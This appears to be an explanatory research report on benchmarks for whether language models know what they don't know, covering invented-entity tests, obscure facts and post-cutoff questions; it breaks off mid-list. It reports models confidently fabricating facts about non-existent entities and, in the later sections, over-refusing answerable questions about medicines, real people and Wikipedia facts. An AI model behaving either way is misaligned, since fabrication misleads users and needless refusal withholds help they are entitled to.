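# Test sets that separate what a language model does not know from what merely looks new to it

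## Not knowing an answer versus not recognising a question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next piece of text from a large body of writing. They pick up facts in the process, so they can answer many questions without looking anything up. They also answer questions when they have no good basis for an answer. Researchers call an answer a hallucination if it is false or unsupported but the model presents it as fact. A model can instead abstain, which means that it gives no substantive answer and says that it does not know or that it doubts the question's premise.

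Many researchers study whether models can tell which questions they can't answer, and whether an observer could tell from a model's internal workings. These studies need questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and most use questions about invented names, obscure facts, or events after the training data ends. Such questions also tend to look unlike anything in the training text. A method that picks them out may therefore be detecting missing knowledge or only unfamiliarity, and on most test sets it would score the same either way.

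### Ignorance, novelty and familiarity

In this report, a model is ignorant of a fact if it lacks the fact or cannot produce it under any reasonable wording of the question. Ignorance is relative to one model and one fact. Presumably nobody recorded what Michael Jordan ate for breakfast on his ninth birthday, so every model is ignorant of it, however much text about Jordan it was trained on.

Input novelty is a property of the question. A question is novel if it, or a name in it, is unlike the training text in spelling, template, topic, date, or tokens (the word fragments into which a model splits its input). Misspelling is the simplest case. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists "Michael Joordan" among the inputs that set off an internal signal for unknown entities. The extra letter makes the name new without changing what the model knows about basketball.

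Familiarity, also called recognition, is the degree to which a model's internal state reflects past exposure to a name. Michael Jordan is familiar to nearly any model, but Michael Batkin is not. When Anthropic researchers tried Batkin's name on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The same name can be more familiar to one model than to another. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, scored 1,200 real Polish people and places for familiarity in twelve models. In the models adapted to Polish, the scores rose with Wikipedia page views (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), while in the others the correlation never exceeded 0.11.

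The three usually occur together because a name that appears often in the training text is familiar to the model, and the same text contains facts about whoever or whatever has that name. But they don't have to occur together for a particular question.

### Stored facts and reachable facts

The definition of ignorance includes the words "under any reasonable wording" because a model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Such a model has the fact but doesn't retrieve it when the question is worded the second way.

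Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned that distinction into a measurement. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote several questions about each. For a question q with c correct and i incorrect sampled answers, the grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i).

A model *encodes* a fact if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. Both give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer, and the model must either continue the passage or answer a question at the end. A model *knows* the fact only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction and each phrased differently. By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly know.

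The strongest models scored only a few percentage points lower on encoding for rarely visited subjects than for popular ones, but often more than 25 points lower on recall. In a test set built from obscure facts, a wrong answer about a minor figure may well mean that the model failed to recall something it has stored.

I would not assume that the 95–98% holds for obscure facts in general. Developers favour Wikipedia as a source of training data, and a passage averaging more than a hundred words may help a model guess, although the researchers screened out guessable completions. They also count a model as knowing a fact only if it succeeds on all four wordings. A model that fails one of them is not ignorant of the fact in the sense used here.

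A newer paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), offers similar evidence from a different method. It gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, that token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while a random token lowered accuracy. The first token of an answer narrows the possibilities, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the fact. But the models' own sampled reasoning also corrected most of the same errors without the cue.

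Two other studies suggest why one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers among a model's low-probability outputs, which are missed when decoding always takes the most likely next token. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. A test set that marks an item "unknown" after one wrong answer therefore mixes facts the model lacks with facts it has but failed to produce.

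### Detectors and their scores

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that several of these studies use, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token in the main stream that runs through them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off. A detector is any method that predicts whether the model knows an answer, using activations, the model's output or text alone.

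*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses a typical procedure. Brzezinka asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, questions of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains. He recorded activations before the model began its answer, then tested how well the activations separated one group of names from another.

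The usual score for such a separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning, which Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, set out. Draw one positive case and one negative case at random; AUROC is the chance that the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting one half:

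AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Only the ranking matters, so AUROC carries no information about what the score measures.

### Four kinds of question

Crossing familiarity with knowledge gives four kinds of question.

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Who directed *12 Angry Men*? | What did Michael Jordan eat for breakfast on his ninth birthday? |
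| **Unfamiliar input** | Who wrote *The High-Bouncing Lover*? (a title F. Scott Fitzgerald considered for *The Great Gatsby*) | Which river runs through Dravelmoor? (an invented town) |

Errors often arise when a model recognises the name in a question but doesn't know the answer. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. It abstained when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

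Unfamiliar names with known answers are harder to find, but rare aliases are one source. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", which refer to the same team. A question that uses a rare alias belongs in the "knows" column only if the model has the fact under the common name. If it then fails on the alias, the model has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from that wording.

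Common test sets fill two of the four cells, familiar questions with known answers and unfamiliar questions with unknown ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides a careful recent example. It replaces the names in real questions with invented ones, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" is paired with "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The shared template removes differences in phrasing, which is an improvement on drawing the two groups from unrelated datasets. But the name is then the only difference, and changing it affects both how familiar the question is and whether the model knows the answer.

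Other designs have the same problem. UnknownBench, a benchmark covered in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), uses false premises and non-existent concepts for its unanswerable half. Ferrando and colleagues used real entities and checked the model's answers, which is better, but they called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right, unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. This removes some of the mixed cases. The labels also apply to whole entities, so a famous player with one unknown detail still counts as known.

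Labels can also hide off-diagonal items. Li and colleagues warn that questions benchmark builders presume known, because they come from Wikipedia, may be unknown to a given model. The smallest Bielik model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes under strict grading, which required five correct samples out of five, and for six under a more lenient rubric. Yet its activations separated the famous athletes from the invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. That score can hardly measure the boundary between what the model could answer about athletes and what it could not.

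### What familiarity alone can score

Suppose a detector responds only to familiarity, scoring every unfamiliar question 1 and every familiar question 0. Researchers use it to pick out questions with unknown answers. The test set holds 100 questions with unknown answers and 100 with known ones, which makes 10,000 pairs with one question of each kind.

If every item lies on the diagonal, all the unknown items score 1, all the known items score 0, and AUROC is 1.0. Now move 10% of each class off the diagonal: ten unknown items have familiar names, and ten known items have unfamiliar ones. The detector ranks 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs correctly. It ties on 1,800 pairs, which count for 900, and gets 100 backwards. AUROC is 9,000 / 10,000, or 0.90. In general, if a share *e* of each class lies off the diagonal,

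AUROC = (1 − e)² + ½ · 2e(1 − e) = 1 − e.

| Share of each class off the diagonal | Familiarity alone | Perfect detector of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |

A detector can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.90, which many papers would report as a success, with no information about knowledge beyond what familiarity supplies. A detector that tracked knowledge but made errors on a random 10% of each class would also score 0.90. The two detectors' errors are distributed differently across the cells, so only separate results for each cell can distinguish them.

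### The two readings

High detection scores therefore have two possible explanations. Detectors may respond to something in the model that marks the absence of a particular fact, or they may respond to unfamiliarity, which often accompanies missing knowledge. These explanations lead to opposite predictions when a question looks familiar but the model doesn't know the answer, or looks unfamiliar but the model does. A detector of missing knowledge should flag the question about Jordan's breakfast and pass the one about Fitzgerald's discarded title, while a detector of unfamiliarity should do the reverse. A real detector may do some of each.

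Researchers have noticed this problem. The Anthropic team wrote that Claude might be aware of its own knowledge in some deeper way, or might just be "making a plausible guess of what it is likely to know about". Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) separated real from invented entities perfectly in Gemma 2 2B. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, they considered whether their probe had picked up surface features of the prompt, and replied that the model's activations also separate common real entities from obscure ones. That is a fair answer to the concern that the probe reads spelling, but it doesn't rule out familiarity, because common and obscure entities differ in familiarity as well as in how much the model knows about them.

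*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) adds a further complication, because probes trained on one model's text also caught hallucinations in text from other models. What counts as unknown depends on the model, so a signal that carries over this well is unlikely to depend mainly on one model's particular gaps in knowledge.

The difference matters most for errors about well-known subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers to 48% of questions even in their most popular group of subjects. A detector of unfamiliarity would tend to miss such errors. It would still screen for invented names with little computation, but it would be a poor basis for saying that a model knows the limits of its own knowledge.

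## Tests built from invented names and terms

The easiest way to write a question that a model can't answer is to make up the thing it asks about. If no animal has the name *Penapis lusitanica*, no training text contains facts about it, and a model that describes its habitat is hallucinating. Researchers don't need an answer key, only a way to tell whether the model abstained. They can also replace items that leak into training data with new ones.

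How unfamiliar these questions look depends on how the researchers make up the names.

### Ways of inventing a name

In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues introduced NonExistentRefusal, a test with two halves. For MixedEntities, they swapped words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. For GeneratedEntities, they asked language models to invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Models often recognised names they had invented themselves as fictional, so using a single model to write the test would have favoured that model. The researchers therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, with the three taking turns in these roles.

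The 13 models tested, all from 2024, did much worse on the mixed names. GPT-4o treated 66% of them as real, against 19% of the generated ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, which did best, the figures were 11% and 2%. If the names really are new, the models knew nothing about any item in either half, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. Perhaps a Latin name with real parts looks too much like the name of an obscure real species. But the two halves also cover different subjects, so the method of invention may not be the whole cause.

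Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined real names on a larger scale. They made some terms by blending fragments of two words and putting the result into an existing term. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". Other terms contain only real words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". To make entities, they split real names into frequent patterns and rarer, more specific parts, then joined a pattern such as "Battle for" to a part such as "Wagner".

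It is also possible to work with letters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wanted statements that a model should class as neither true nor false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." They cut real names of cities, countries, drugs and diseases into overlapping runs of two or three letters and counted how often one run follows another. With two-letter runs, "ability" contributes the steps ab → bi → il → li → it → ty. The chance of moving from run i to run j is

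P(j | i) = count(i → j) / Σₓ count(i → x),

where the sum covers every run x that follows i in the real names. A program strings runs together by these odds until it reaches an ending. The results sound right for their category, but the spelling is new. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, reused these "Neither" statements as cases in which a model ought to suspend belief.

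In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) made up 100 entities by hand for a benchmark called BeQu. Some have unfamiliar names, like the Valdora Strait, while others have names made entirely of familiar parts, like "U-Bahn Dresden". A model only has to fail to recognise the name to doubt the Valdora Strait, but it could reject "U-Bahn Dresden" because it knows that Dresden has no underground railway.

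Some things that don't exist can still look familiar to a language model. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented names generated from letter statistics with places and things from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. They matched one set of invented names to the fictional ones on letter pairs to reduce differences in spelling. Then they put 100 statements from one group before a question about a real fact and recorded how often a model stopped calling the fact true. Across 21 models, this generally happened more often with invented statements than with fictional ones, and models often stopped accepting more than half of the facts they had accepted before.

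Neither Bikini Bottom nor the invented city of Eustapor exists, so non-existence can't explain that difference. Familiarity might, but the models also have plenty of information about Bikini Bottom and none about Eustapor, so familiarity and knowledge still vary together in this comparison.

### Checking that nothing has the name

Recombining real names often produces other real names. Jung and Gonen searched for each of their 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared there word for word in one of four capitalisations. This removed 31,001 candidates (28.3%). About a ninth of the discarded candidates occurred only once in Dolma, so searching a smaller collection would have missed many of them. Jung and Gonen then thinned the entities so that no pattern appeared more than 20 times, which left 62,411 concepts (36,901 terms and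 25,510 entities).

Bang and colleagues checked their mixed names only against the lists that supplied the parts. They say the species database holds over 145,000 records, but biologists have named well over a million species, so some mixed names may belong to real organisms that the database lacks. They checked the generated names with a web search, which suits names of bookshops and headphones better than a fixed list would.

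Even a very large corpus has gaps, and an exact search misses small changes of wording. Jung and Gonen checked for both problems in a subset of 2,260 concepts. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. They also had the model suggest rewordings with the same meaning, and found at least one in Dolma for 156 concepts (6.9%).

Neither figure is an exact error rate. The web check returned an error or no result for another 150 concepts, so it may have missed some real ones. Other concepts were wrongly flagged because their reworded "variant" has a different meaning. Jung and Gonen found 13 of these among 42 flagged concepts they inspected by hand, including "vibratory coefficients", which had become "vibration coefficients". Excluding either group of concepts changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the averages are still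 reliable. But a few in every hundred "non-existent" concepts are probably real, which matters to anyone using them as individual labels, for instance to train a detector.

A nonexistent term can also become real later. The BeQu list includes the "iPhone 19 Pro", which will be a bad test item as soon as Apple sells a phone by that name. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a term coined in 2025 could pass the PhantomBench filter and still be common in a recent model's training data.

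A model's ignorance of a name depends on whether the name was in its training data, which researchers can seldom check. OLMo 7B is an exception among the models in PhantomBench, because its developers pretrained it on Dolma itself. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad report screening the strings in their "Neither" statements against a geographic database, biomedical resources, word lists and web searches, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every string is absent from the training data.

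An invented name can still carry information, even if a perfect check has shown that it is new. One PhantomBench entity is the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". A model that answers "Melbourne" when asked where it takes place has made a sensible inference from the name, but the scoring counts the answer as a hallucination unless the model expresses enough doubt. All six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full benchmark answered "where" questions about invented festivals more often than "when" questions; for Mistral 7B the rates were 57% and 33%. Inference from the name may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because most of the models show a similar gap for medical terms, which rarely contain a place.

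### Results on PhantomBench and BeQu

Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of responses in which a model does not abstain:

HR = (number of non-abstaining responses) / (number of responses).

They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the responses, after comparing its verdicts with those of four people on 120 examples. They counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, suggested that the user meant another term, asked for context, or openly guessed at a meaning from the parts of the name.

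On average, the six models tested on the full benchmark, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, hallucinated in 16.2% of responses when asked whether the concept exists and in 33.4% when asked what it means. The averages were 22.0% for questions about dates and 28.7% for questions about places. Rates varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of its responses overall, and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. Without Gemma 3, the average rates for existence and meaning fall to about 10% and 23%, but the gap between them remains.

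That gap is informative because both questions concern the same concept, and the model has no facts about it. "Does the term X actually exist?" leaves open whether X is real, while "What does X mean?" presupposes that it is. A hallucination rate on invented concepts therefore partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise.

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models in all, most of them on subsets of about 1,000 concepts. The newest were two small, fast models from Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table compares their hallucination rates with those of an older model in the same line, in per cent, first for terms and then for entities.

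| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 / 10.4 | 33.2 / 31.7 | 12.5 / 37.8 | 16.4 / 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 / 8.7 | 37.0 / 18.9 | 7.0 / 10.8 | 19.2 / 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 / 9.0 | 41.6 / 30.8 | 14.1 / 14.3 | 27.1 / 27.7 |

Newer models are not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight comparisons. It did better than 2.5 Flash on every type of question about entities, but worse on every type about terms.

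Larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less either. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Specialised training gave mixed results. MedGemma 4B hallucinated about invented medical terms in 47% of responses, compared with 90% for the general model it derives from, but the legal model SaulLM 7B hallucinated in 90%, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

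When asked directly, reasoning models mostly answered that a concept was fictional, but they did badly on the other questions. GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. I would put little weight on that comparison because the rates cover only finished answers, and at medium effort the model finished only a quarter of its answers to "where" questions about terms before it hit the length limit.

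Giordano and Razniewski tested somewhat stronger models in September and October 2026. They asked each model to list everything it knew about each of 100 non-existent entities in short factual statements, and to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43, and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek produced the longest lists, with roughly 45 statements per entity when it didn't return an empty list. The instructions had suggested 50 to 100 statements for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for less popular ones, so DeepSeek's lists about non-existent places were nearly as long as those suggested for famous ones.

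None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether those models still have the problem. Many commercial chatbots also now search the web before they answer, which complicates testing. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. That is useful to the person asking, but a model can abstain because its search found nothing, without having any sense of what it knows.

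Differences among the invented concepts also help show whether models respond to missing knowledge or to unfamiliarity. Jung and Gonen found that, across seven open models, models hallucinated more about concepts that a language model rates as more probable text (a rank correlation of 0.19) and about those that most resemble the real concept they came from (0.21). The correlations are weak, but each has the same sign in all seven models. Since a model has no facts about any of these concepts, differences in knowledge can't explain the pattern. Something closer to input novelty apparently affects whether a model abstains.

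### Invented concepts as stand-ins for rare ones

Few users ask about invented concepts such as "entermolecule chemistry", but many ask about rare diseases and obscure legal doctrines, where hallucination does more harm and researchers struggle to obtain answer keys at scale. Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare real ones. If they are right, researchers could use a test that needs no answer key to predict how a model will behave on questions whose answer keys are hard to obtain.

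To support the claim, they collected real concepts from the same sources and divided them into rare ones, with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, with at least 500. They measured abstention rates in 64 settings, which combined eight models, four question types, and two kinds of concept (terms and entities). Rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with rates on rare concepts, but at only 0.306 with rates on common ones.

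They also compared the ways in which models abstain. For each kind of concept, they worked out what share of a model's abstentions fell into each of five styles, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting a likely typo. The total variation distance between two such distributions p and q is

TVD = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|,

which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The median distance across the eight models was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts. Between invented and common concepts it was 0.43. Invented and rare concepts were the closest pair for every model, so the similarity in style doesn't depend on one or two unusual models.

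This is decent evidence that models generally respond to invented concepts much as they respond to rare ones. It is much weaker evidence about individual questions, because each of the 64 data points is an average over many concepts. Suppose one model abstains on 90% of the concepts that look unusual to it, and another on 30%. Abstention rates on invented and rare concepts will then correlate across models, even if neither model can tell which rare concepts it knows. The correlation also doesn't show whether the two rates are similar in size. It would be a perfect 1.0 if every model abstained exactly half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones.

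Abstention on invented concepts correlates less strongly with abstention on common concepts than with abstention on rare ones, although general caution should affect all three. This difference is hard to read as proof that something more specific links invented concepts with rare ones, because many models rarely abstain on common concepts, and rates bunched near zero leave less variation to correlate.

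General caution seems to play a part. The models with the lowest hallucination rates on PhantomBench (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real concepts. The *HalluLens* results show a similar pattern. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models questions that Wikipedia can answer and questions about invented names. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of the invented names as real, averaged over the two halves of the test, but refused 83% of the Wikipedia questions. Mistral Nemo accepted 83% and refused 1%. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between accepting invented names and refusing Wikipedia questions is about −0.82, calculated from the published figures. Some of those refusals were surely right, since a small model doesn't know everything in Wikipedia. But a low acceptance rate on invented names isn't enough to tell whether a model judges well or refuses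 a lot.

Models may also refuse for reasons unrelated to what they know. Bang and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 models refused to discuss invented medicines because they generally decline questions about medicines, including real ones. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people in BeQu, and for at most 16 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it reluctant to discuss people. Such reluctance would look like honesty about not knowing on a test of invented people.

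Invented entities also read differently from rare real ones. Two fluent English speakers rated 50 invented terms and 60 invented entities on five-point scales, alongside 10 rare real terms and 12 rare real entities. For terms, Jung and Gonen found no significant difference in plausibility (3.89 for invented, 3.50 for rare) or specificity (3.06 and 3.25). With only ten real terms, only a large difference would have shown up, and the two raters hardly agreed on which terms were plausible. Invented entities scored clearly lower than rare ones on specificity (2.64 against 3.62). A name like "Methods in Intelligent Human" sounds less like one particular thing than a real conference name does, and that alone might lead a model to ask for context or start guessing.

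Invented and rare concepts differ most in what counts as a good answer. A model should always abstain on an invented concept, but a rare concept is real, and the model may well have stored facts about it, as Calderon and colleagues found. The proxy analysis compares how often models abstain and how they phrase it, but it doesn't test whether they abstain on the rare concepts they know nothing about and answer questions on the others. A detector that flagged every rare name would fit the proxy perfectly but discard many correct answers.

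### Doubting that a thing exists

If X is invented, the question "Where was X discovered?" rests on the false premise that somebody discovered X, and a good response rejects that premise. The question about Michael Jordan's ninth-birthday breakfast has no false premise, since Jordan is real and presumably ate something. To abstain, a model must recognise Jordan and still register that it lacks this detail. A model could reject every invented name by following a simple rule to doubt unfamiliar names, yet have no information about which details it lacks for the people and places it recognises.

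With common concepts in PhantomBench, models much more often decline to answer while assuming that the concept exists, for example by replying that it has no particular date of origin. Jung and Gonen interpret many of these replies as judgements that the question doesn't apply, or that the model can't reliably infer the answer. When models decline to answer about invented and rare concepts, their replies tend to express doubt about the concept itself.

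Expressing doubt about a concept doesn't always prevent hallucination either. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 17% contained false or made-up claims about something related. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there didn't appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then described, with no apparent doubt, a real-sounding incident in which a train derailment in Atlanta grounded a Delta plane.

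Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give a definition broad enough for both kinds of gap. Let K stand for what a model has learned. A statement φ is neither true nor false for that model if it has too little support for φ and too little for its negation:

P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ,

where ζ and ξ are thresholds. This could apply to a perfectly real city. They give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false on any map but may fall outside K for a model that never came across Bissau in training. It could equally apply to a missing detail about somebody famous.

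Their dataset is much narrower than the definition. Every "Neither" statement pairs made-up names or words, while the true and false statements use real ones. A probe that picks out the "Neither" class may therefore be detecting only unfamiliar names.

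## Tests built from obscure facts and events after the training cutoff

Researchers who want real questions that a model probably can't answer usually ask about facts that few texts mention or events after the model's training cutoff. Unlike questions about invented towns, these have true answers, so researchers can check whether the model knew them after all. Many test sets include no such check and count every item as unknown.

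### How researchers choose obscure items

Outsiders can seldom count how often a name occurs in a model's training data, so they usually use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that uses this measure, because existing sets asked mostly about popular subjects. The researchers drew facts of 16 types at random from Wikidata, a public database, and used templates to turn each fact into a question. Every question comes with the page views of its subject and of its answer.

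"Obscure" can mean different things even when popularity is measured. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks PopQA questions by the average popularity of the subject and the answer, so a question about a village that few people look up counts as popular if the answer is "France".

Other test sets use other proxies for how often an entity appears in training text. EntityQuestions uses the number of links to an entity's Wikipedia page, and *Head-to-Tail* (2023) uses audience votes for films and published works for scholars. *TailNLG* (2026) notes that the field has no accepted definition of an obscure entity. It counts an entity as obscure if it has few Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia page in only one of three languages. Researchers can count appearances directly only when the training text is public, as PhantomBench did with Dolma.

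Page views track familiarity fairly well in general. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured how probable a model finds a name e made of L tokens:

Fam(e) = (1/L) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it).

Across 22 models, this measure correlated with page views at 0.70 on average, and never below 0.51. It also depends on spelling, since a name made of common words is probable text even if nobody has written about its owner. Page views can be a very poor guide to what a model knows for particular groups of names. Brzezinka found near-zero correlations for Polish names in models not adapted to Polish. Interest in a subject such as Greenland can also jump after the training data ends, so *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only earlier views.

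### Why a rare fact may still be a known one

Models know less about obscure things, but an obscure entity is not necessarily unknown to them. Giordano and Razniewski grouped real entities by their number of Wikidata statements and asked GPT-5.4 to list what it knew about each. It produced 24% of the reference facts for entities with fewer than 20 statements, 29% for the middle group, and 39% for those with 50 or more. But its statements were about equally accurate for the least documented entities (76% correct) and the best documented (79%).

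Calderon and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model can store rare facts it fails to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study, and it could directly recall 63% of those stored facts. Letting it reason first raised recall by 20 percentage points. A researcher who labelled the rare facts "unknown" for this model would therefore have mislabelled most of them.

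Labels based on rarity would have been much more accurate for a small model. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the same benchmark's facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. A fact's rarity is the same for every model, so these labels become less accurate as models improve.

Obscure questions are also more often unusable. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports an audit, done without looking at models' answers, that accepted 83.6% of test questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but only 42.6% from PopQA. The audit was done for one experiment, so a rejected question isn't necessarily wrong, but if a question is ambiguous or has a faulty answer key, failing it isn't evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

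### Dating an event and dating a model

Writing a post-cutoff question requires knowing when the event happened and when the model's knowledge ends. News archives provide the event dates. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They read all the drafts and kept 1,713.

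Many of the rejected questions could have been answered before the news item appeared. One asked when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022, which anyone can work out from a calendar. Another, drafted from a 2022 article, asked who had won the previous year's Grand National. The researchers also rejected a question about the date of a film premiere. They kept questions about surprises, such as the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive.

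The end of a model's knowledge is harder to date. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model questions in order of date, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the points where the average score drops. The dates they found often differ from the cutoff the developer states and from the one the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
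|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |

Where there are two drops, the model's knowledge becomes sparser before it ends. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. *Dated Data* (2024) gives two reasons why knowledge can run out before the stated cutoff date: web crawls contain a lot of text older than the crawl, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates leave old versions of pages in the data.

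Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two cutoff dates for each model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the training data runs to January 2026, but knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only to August 2025. Researchers who need a single date have to choose between the two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Re-Search* (2026) lists July 2025, when the training data ends, rather than January 2025, when Anthropic says the model's most reliable knowledge ends.

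*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimated models' training cutoffs by asking them about past economic outcomes month by month. The estimates were up to eight months earlier than the dates developers gave. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's public summary of the training data points to a cutoff of about May 2025, but *Re-Search* reports that Jia's audit put it later, in July.

If a model's knowledge ends before its stated cutoff, some questions in the "known" half of a test set are really unknown, and if it extends past the cutoff, some in the "unknown" half are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example of the second error. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023,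 it gave the correct date, 15 November. The governments did not announce the meeting until 8 November, but newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the answer may have been a guess.

Either way, the model's first reply depended on the cutoff date it assumed. A model can decline a question because of the date in it, without assessing whether it has learned the fact. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release, since its weights can't contain information about those events.

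A model can still guess correctly about events well after its training cutoff. A tennis semi-final has two possible winners, so a model that picks one will be right about half the time. Pęzik and colleagues tested one model on 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and 7.9% of its answers got full marks, through guesses or marking errors. The model it was built from declined nearly all questions about 2025 and got none right. A low score on such questions may therefore reflect reluctance to guess as well as lack of knowledge.

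### EHQ-3000

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, combined these kinds of question in one benchmark. EHQ-3000, named after the Epistemic Honesty Quotient that it measures, has 750 questions in each of four categories:

- invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works;
- events after the latest cutoff of any model tested, in politics, science and technology, sport, world affairs and economics;
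- obscure but documented facts about culture, geography, history, science and sport;
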